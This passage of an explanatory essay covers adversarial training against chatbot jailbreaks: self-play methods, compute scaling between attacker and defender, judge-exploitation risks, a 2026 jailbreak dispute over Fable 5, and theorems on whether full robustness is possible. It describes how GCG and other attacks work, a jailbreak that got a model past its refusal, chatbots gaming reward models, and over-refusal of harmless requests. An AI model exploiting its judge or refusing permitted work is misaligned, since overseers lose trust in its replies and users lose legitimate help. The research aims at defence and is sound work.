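| WildGuardTest (prepared prompts) | Qwen3Guard | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak (prepared prompts) | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| GCG | GPT-4o | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | GPT-4o | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

The first two tests use prompts written in advance. The other four search for prompts that work against the model being tested, and MAGIC's defender did much worse against most of them. In a multi-turn test, at least one of ten strategies succeeded against it for 85% of harmful requests, compared with 95% for the original model.

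Wen and colleagues observed that their attacker gradually stopped finding better attacks, and they interpreted this as an equilibrium. But at an equilibrium of the full game, no prompt should reliably produce a harmful reply, and AutoDAN-Turbo found one for more than half of the requests. The training attacker had probably become unable to find the attacks that remained, as had some of the Go attackers. Training in turns can also cycle instead of converging, as Balcan and colleagues showed for classifiers, and neither method averages its strategies over time as regret matching does.

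### Whether the attacker needs to learn

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 51% of the time after fixed training and 37% after self-play, but self-play's starting requests also come from WildJailbreak. On a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, self-play did very slightly worse than fixed training for all four standard chatbots they tested.

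Wen and colleagues' results are also mixed. In their experiment, letting the attacker learn made the defender more useful but not harder to attack. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against full MAGIC, and 12.7% of the time when they froze the attacker and trained only the defender. But the defender trained against a frozen attacker answered 81% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 94.5% for full MAGIC, and it was worse at following ordinary instructions.

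Attack success alone is a poor measure of these methods because a model that resists attacks may also refuse harmless requests. A version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to 2.4%, but it answered only 53% of benign requests worded to look harmful. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama trained with latent adversarial training, which resisted most attacks better than Self-RedTeam but answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous.

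### Attack and defence as models grow

These experiments used fairly small chatbots. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied how the contest between attacker and defender changes as models grow and both sides use more computing power. The experiments mostly used classifiers built from language models, because a classifier's mistakes are easy to identify. The tasks included detecting spam, rating film reviews and deciding which of two chatbot replies was less harmful. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

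The main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. At each step it uses gradients to pick promising replacements for them, tries these and keeps the best. For adversarial training, Howe and colleagues added 200 attacked examples to a pool in each round and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. They made the attack stronger as training went on by increasing it from 8 steps to 64.

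Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 post by FAR.AI on early results from this project, reports that random differences between training runs could affect robustness more than a doubling in size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

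Adversarial training helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, as the Redwood researchers had expected, but they needed more computation overall.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing an attacker needed for a 2% chance of fooling the model on a given input. They plotted this against the computing spent on adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope $s$ of the resulting line describes the relationship

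$$\text{attack cost}\;\propto\;(\text{defence cost})^{s}.$$

With a slope of 1, doubling the resources used for defence would double the resources needed for an attack. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their resources. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times the resources would make an attack require only ten times as much.

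But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues project that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Their projection extends well beyond the models they tested, and it assumes that the attacker uses the kind of attack the model was trained on. Large models kept most of their robustness when the researchers inserted the ten tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text, but no model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning. An attacker can easily move the tokens, much like using a larger ring in Go.

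Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and worked on the study, was cautious about what scale would achieve. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), he said that defending a model still took orders of magnitude more computing than attacking it. He added that larger models are harder to attack but are also more valuable targets, which may cancel out the benefit.

### Attacks on deployed chatbots

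In October 2025, researchers from several leading AI companies and universities reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the dozen published defences they tested for language models. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported since 2025 that they train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. All three report improvements, but none says it has solved the problem.

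Gleave has since become more optimistic. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the introduction to a podcast interview with him, he now thinks careful deployment can contain the risk of terrible misuse. His reasons include monitoring models' written reasoning and internal activity, and the strong safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic use against biological and similar threats. These are mostly extra layers of defence around a model, so his optimism is not evidence that adversarial training alone would be enough. For a few hundred dollars, FAR.AI's automated attacks can still find jailbreaks for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok that work across a whole subject, such as cybersecurity.

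### A reply is only as safe as its judge

In both theorems, "safe" means that the judge gave the reply a good score. If the judge mistakes a harmful reply for a harmless one, the defender can be at a perfect equilibrium and still give that reply. Training is also unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the attacker gets no reward for harm that the judge misses and so learns to try other attacks.

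The defender can also learn to refuse too much if training treats harmless requests as harmful. In MAGIC, whether the defender should have refused depends on the original request, not the attacker's rewritten version. If the attacker rewrites a harmful request so heavily that it becomes harmless, the defender still earns 1.5 for refusing and only 0.5 for a good answer.

Liu and colleagues present evidence that Self-RedTeam did more than learn to score well with its judge. Training with Qwen3Guard as the judge and testing with WildGuard gave slightly better safety results on most measures than using WildGuard for both. Attacks also succeeded less often in tests that used other judges, including GPT-4o.

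Wen and colleagues' results are less reassuring. The original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 25% of undisguised HarmBench requests according to Qwen3Guard, and to 26% according to GPT-4o. After MAGIC training, which used Qwen3Guard as the judge, the figures were 1.9% and 13.4%. Self-RedTeam's figures were 4.7% and 19.4% even though its training used WildGuard, so overfitting to one judge can't fully explain the gap between Qwen3Guard's and GPT-4o's figures. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard may miss some of the same harmful replies, or differences between the two test set-ups may account for some of the gap.

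Gleave thinks this problem affects alignment methods in general. Developers commonly train a chatbot to maximize the score of a reward model, which is itself trained on people's preferences. In his 2024 talk, he said that a reward model may reward some harmful replies because it never captures those preferences accurately. FAR.AI's post argues that the chatbot will usually learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. More capable chatbots should be better at this, and people may not notice the resulting harm, such as a subtle security flaw in a program. If this argument is right, adversarial training can't fix alignment until someone makes the reward model robust.

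One answer is that, at any point in training, the judge needs to be accurate only on the replies the chatbot currently produces and others like them, which are a small share of all possible replies. Developers can have people label a sample of recent replies, retrain the judge on them, let the chatbot change a little, and repeat.

This works only if the chatbot changes slowly between updates. A common way to slow it down is to penalize it for moving away from an earlier version of itself. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best strategy gives each reply a probability proportional to

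$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the earlier version's probability of giving reply $y$ and $r(y)$ is the judge's score. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. If scores run from −1 to 1, training can then multiply the odds of a top-scoring reply over a bottom-scoring one by up to $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. In principle, that leaves plenty of room to reach even very unlikely replies that the judge gets wrong. Wen and colleagues used no such penalty. Both teams stopped training after about 200 steps, which probably limited the change more than the penalty did, and neither updated its judge during training.

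Frequent updates also can't help where people are unable to recognize a bad reply, and they protect the judge only on the prompts that come up in training. A later attacker can choose very different prompts, and the chatbot may respond with replies that neither the judge nor the people training it have seen.

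## Theorems that no chatbot can be made safe from every prompt

If self-play training reached an exact equilibrium, it could in theory produce a chatbot that replies safely to every prompt, but other theorems seem to rule such a chatbot out. The question mattered in practice in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models after researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards by prompting.

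### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests and replies.

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that, two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House about a way around these safeguards. Senior officials then spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

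Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood the concern to be about the jailbreak, and replied that it suspected no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) instead attributes the order to a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

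Security experts mostly disputed the danger. Katie Moussouris, who had read the research on the jailbreak, said the researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code with known flaws. It refused at first, but they eventually got it to write scripts to test whether a repair worked. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she called this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, arguing that other models could do the same work. These objections don't show whether a developer could block every jailbreak.

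The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This repair amounted to one round of adversarial training, with outsiders as the adversary, but the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the classifier blocked.

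In the same announcement, Anthropic called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The company compared jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, which no program entirely avoids, but it offered no proof. Researchers have published at least three theorems that might supply one. A chatbot that refuses everything is safe from every prompt, so a useful test of each theorem is whether it has a premise that excludes such a chatbot.

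### How a long prompt can draw out a rare behaviour

In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour that training has made rare but has not removed. They described a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The source $P_-$ produces bad text, and $P_+$ produces everything else the model might write. The weight $\alpha$ is the probability that a text comes from $P_-$, and good training makes it very small.

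A prompt acts as evidence about which source is writing. Suppose the attacker fills it with sentences that are each $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to come from $P_-$ as from $P_+$, given the sentences before them. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad source after $n$ sentences are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}.$$

To reduce the share of the good source to $\epsilon$, the attacker therefore needs about

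$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\beta}$$

sentences. The length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

Suppose the bad source's weight $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence is ten times as likely under the bad source. Six sentences make the two sources equally likely, and eight raise the bad source's share to 99%. Now suppose much better training squares the weight, reducing it a millionfold to one in a trillion. The attacker then needs 12 sentences for even odds and 14 for 99%, which is six more in each case.

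The theorem doesn't apply to a chatbot that refuses everything, because it has no bad source and $\alpha$ is exactly zero. Training alone may never bring $\alpha$ to zero, since a neural network normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability. But a positive probability of harm is not enough for the theorem to apply. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply to any prompt once in a trillion times, regardless of what came before, no prompt can raise that probability. The theorem also assumes that the bad source stays recognizably different from the good one throughout the prompt. People sometimes leave out this assumption when they summarize the theorem as "whatever a model can do, a prompt can make it do".

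Developers can try to undermine that assumption. If each sentence were only 1% more likely under the bad source, reaching even odds from one in a million would take about 1,400 sentences instead of six. Developers can also train a chatbot to refuse after the kind of text an attacker would use to bring out the bad source. If this works for all such text, the model no longer contains a source that keeps misbehaving after it, and the theorem no longer applies. Wolf and colleagues suspected that common training methods can instead make attacks easier, because they separate good behaviour from bad more sharply, so each sentence of an attack shifts the odds further.

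The theorem also doesn't rule out arbitrary robustness in principle if prompt length is limited, because for any limit, some weight is small enough. With the same tenfold ratio and a limit of 20 sentences, a weight of $10^{-22}$ keeps the bad source's share to about 1%. But the theorem suggests that the required weight can be extremely small. A million tokens hold roughly 50,000 sentences, and keeping the share to 1% at that length requires a weight of about $10^{-50{,}002}$.

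### A theorem borrowed from Gödel

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts the incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev is a researcher, publicized Vassilev's proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026).

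Vassilev starts with a policy, an organization's rules about which prompts to block. He assumes prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. The policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen a blocked one by putting a question about the weather in front of it and telling the model to ignore the question. He treats every guardrail, from filters on training data to classifiers, as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and it can verify the proof. His theorem is that for every checker, some truth about the blocked prompts exists that it cannot accept, whatever proof it receives.

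The unprovable truth is about the length of computer programs, and the argument comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Only finitely many programs fit in, say, a million bits, and each prints at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so some of them can only be printed by a longer program. If the checker could verify this for a particular prompt, somebody could write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and prints the prompt that the proof is about.

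This search program, including the checker, might be 100,000 bits long. It would have printed a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits to print it, which is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a statement. A larger checker just requires a larger starting number, because doubling the number adds only about one bit to the search program.

Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker cannot establish how long a program must be to print a certain prompt, but that length has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful. The proof also takes its prompts from the set that the policy blocks, so none of them gets through.

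The problem is clearest for a chatbot that refuses every prompt, which the theorem's premises allow. This chatbot blocks infinitely many prompts, and the checker cannot prove how complex most of them are, so the theorem holds even though no attacker can get past the chatbot. Vassilev defines an aligned system as one that also processes acceptable prompts, but his proof never uses that part of the definition.

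A second version of the theorem covers real chatbots, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. Its proof has two cases. In one, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, so there is no true statement for the checker to miss. The other requires a search program shorter than the prompts it searches for. A prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters each, is roughly 32 million bits long. The search program has to include the checker, and if the checker is a language model with a billion 16-bit parameters, that alone takes 16 billion bits. Any prompt that fits in the window can be printed by a far shorter program that simply contains it, so the contradiction never arises.

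A finite number of prompts also means that a perfect policy exists, provided each prompt has a right answer. It could be a table listing every prompt and whether to block it. Such a table is logically possible but far too large for anyone to build.

### Programs that no rulebook can clear

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a sounder impossibility result for AI agents that write code. In its setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for programs it allows and one for programs it forbids. Every entry must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

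Suppose the only rule is that a program must never open a certain vault. An assistant can write a program that works on a puzzle and opens the vault only if it finds a solution. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The puzzle can be to run any given computation until it stops, so having evidence of safety for every safe program of this kind would mean having evidence that each computation that runs forever never stops. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules that out.

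Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when he wrote, is that no such number exists. His simulated tests ran the program for up to a million steps, and all of them allowed it. The gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify that the program is safe.

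He proved similar results for two other rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only up to a time limit | Yes | Yes |

Seeing a program open a safe it is forbidden to open proves a violation, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will. Leaks are harder to confirm, because that requires comparing what the program does with different secrets. If it has published five lines when run with one secret and only four with another, that difference doesn't yet prove a leak, since the second run may still publish a fifth.

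A time limit makes every rule checkable, but any gatekeeper that is always right must spend about the whole limit on some programs. Otherwise an assistant could write a program that, within the limit, runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted.

Here a premise does rule out refusing everything, because it requires the gatekeeper to allow every safe program as well as forbid every unsafe one. If the gatekeeper didn't have to allow every safe program, it could simply forbid them all. It could also use a less restrictive rule. If programs can open the safe only with one particular instruction, the gatekeeper could allow every program that doesn't contain that instruction. This would block every unsafe program, but also safe programs that contain the instruction and never run it.

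Adding rules to a rulebook helps but never makes it complete. Pérez-Acle proved that any rulebook of $n$ bits that allows no forbidden program also leaves out a compliant program of about $n$ bits. But he doesn't claim that AI agents fail in practice, and his simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are deliberately designed rather than typical. He proposes that gatekeepers aim for a checkable list that contains everything they must allow and nothing they must refuse, and leave open how to treat the programs in between.

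The theorem applies most directly to agents that write and run code. A chatbot's reply in ordinary text has a maximum length, and a filter can check all of it before the user sees it. Judging whether the text is harmful may be difficult, but it doesn't require predicting a computation that might run forever.

### Safe and fully useful

Pérez-Acle's theorem limits what a rulebook can achieve if it has to be both safe and fully useful. Chatbots also face a simpler conflict between safety and usefulness, which doesn't depend on logic or computing power. Vassilev gives the example of a user who asks how people break the encryption that banks use. The user may want a history, an academic discussion or instructions for an attack, and the chatbot may not be able to tell which from the text.

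Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the same request to find flaws in a piece of code, and 990 of them want to repair the code while 10 want to attack it. A rule based only on the text must treat them all alike. Blocking the request fails the 990 defenders, and answering it helps the 10 attackers. More adversarial training can't fix this, because no single label for the request is right for every sender. The existence condition fails here for the same reason it fails for a photograph that an attacker has turned uniformly grey.

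Fable 5's safeguards involve this choice. In a later post on them, Anthropic lists activities that both attackers and professional testers carry out, such as developing exploits, and says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorization. It blocks requests for help with these activities in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through a wide margin before it reaches anything dangerous.

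Knowing who the user is can ease the conflict, which is why a model like Mythos 5 can have fewer safeguards when only chosen organizations use it. Refusing is also less of a problem if another model can take over, as Opus 4.8 does for Fable 5.

### What the theorems leave open about cost

These theorems don't establish how much computation an attack requires. A developer might accept that some harmful prompts exist as long as finding them takes more computation than any attacker has. The existence of a harmful prompt is weak evidence against this kind of robustness, since some inputs, such as the factors of a huge number, are easy to describe but practically impossible to find.

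Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing a prompt. Pérez-Acle's program is easy to write, but a gatekeeper can refuse it with almost no loss of usefulness, because few users need a program that opens a safe if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem comes closest to showing how much effort an attack takes. If its assumptions hold, the attacker can use text that is typical of the bad source, and another model that behaves like that source could write plenty of it. The attack would then take little effort, and each further reduction in $\alpha$ would help the defender very little. Whether the assumptions hold for a particular chatbot is an empirical question. The theorem assumes that training has left the bad source in place, so it can't show that better training would fail to remove it.

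Measurements are more informative than these theorems. In Howe and colleagues' experiments on classifiers built from language models, more adversarial training increased the compute needed for an attack, but by less than it increased the compute spent on defence. This puts the defender at a disadvantage, but it falls far short of showing that defence is impossible.

### Monitoring and updating

Vassilev advises developers to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and to update the policy whenever they find one. Prompts that worked against the old rules may not work against the new ones. The advice is reasonable even though his theorem doesn't prove it necessary. Go programs that learned to beat every known attack kept losing to new ones, and published defences for chatbots have a similar record.

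Anthropic has adopted much the same approach. It considers how much harm a jailbreak allows instead of treating any jailbreak as a failure of the whole system. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale from 0 to 4 for rating jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could obtain them.

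The first of these depends on what else is available. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have had a high rating. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this reasoning, the jailbreak that led to the June order was minor, because every other model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit it produced.

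The company also set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and it is forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It hopes that it and its partners will find serious jailbreaks before attackers do. If an attacker finds one first, an update can stop the technique from working again, but it can't take back what the model has already revealed. Updating also requires control over every copy of the model, so if a developer has published a model's parameters, attackers can keep using the old version after a safer one is released.
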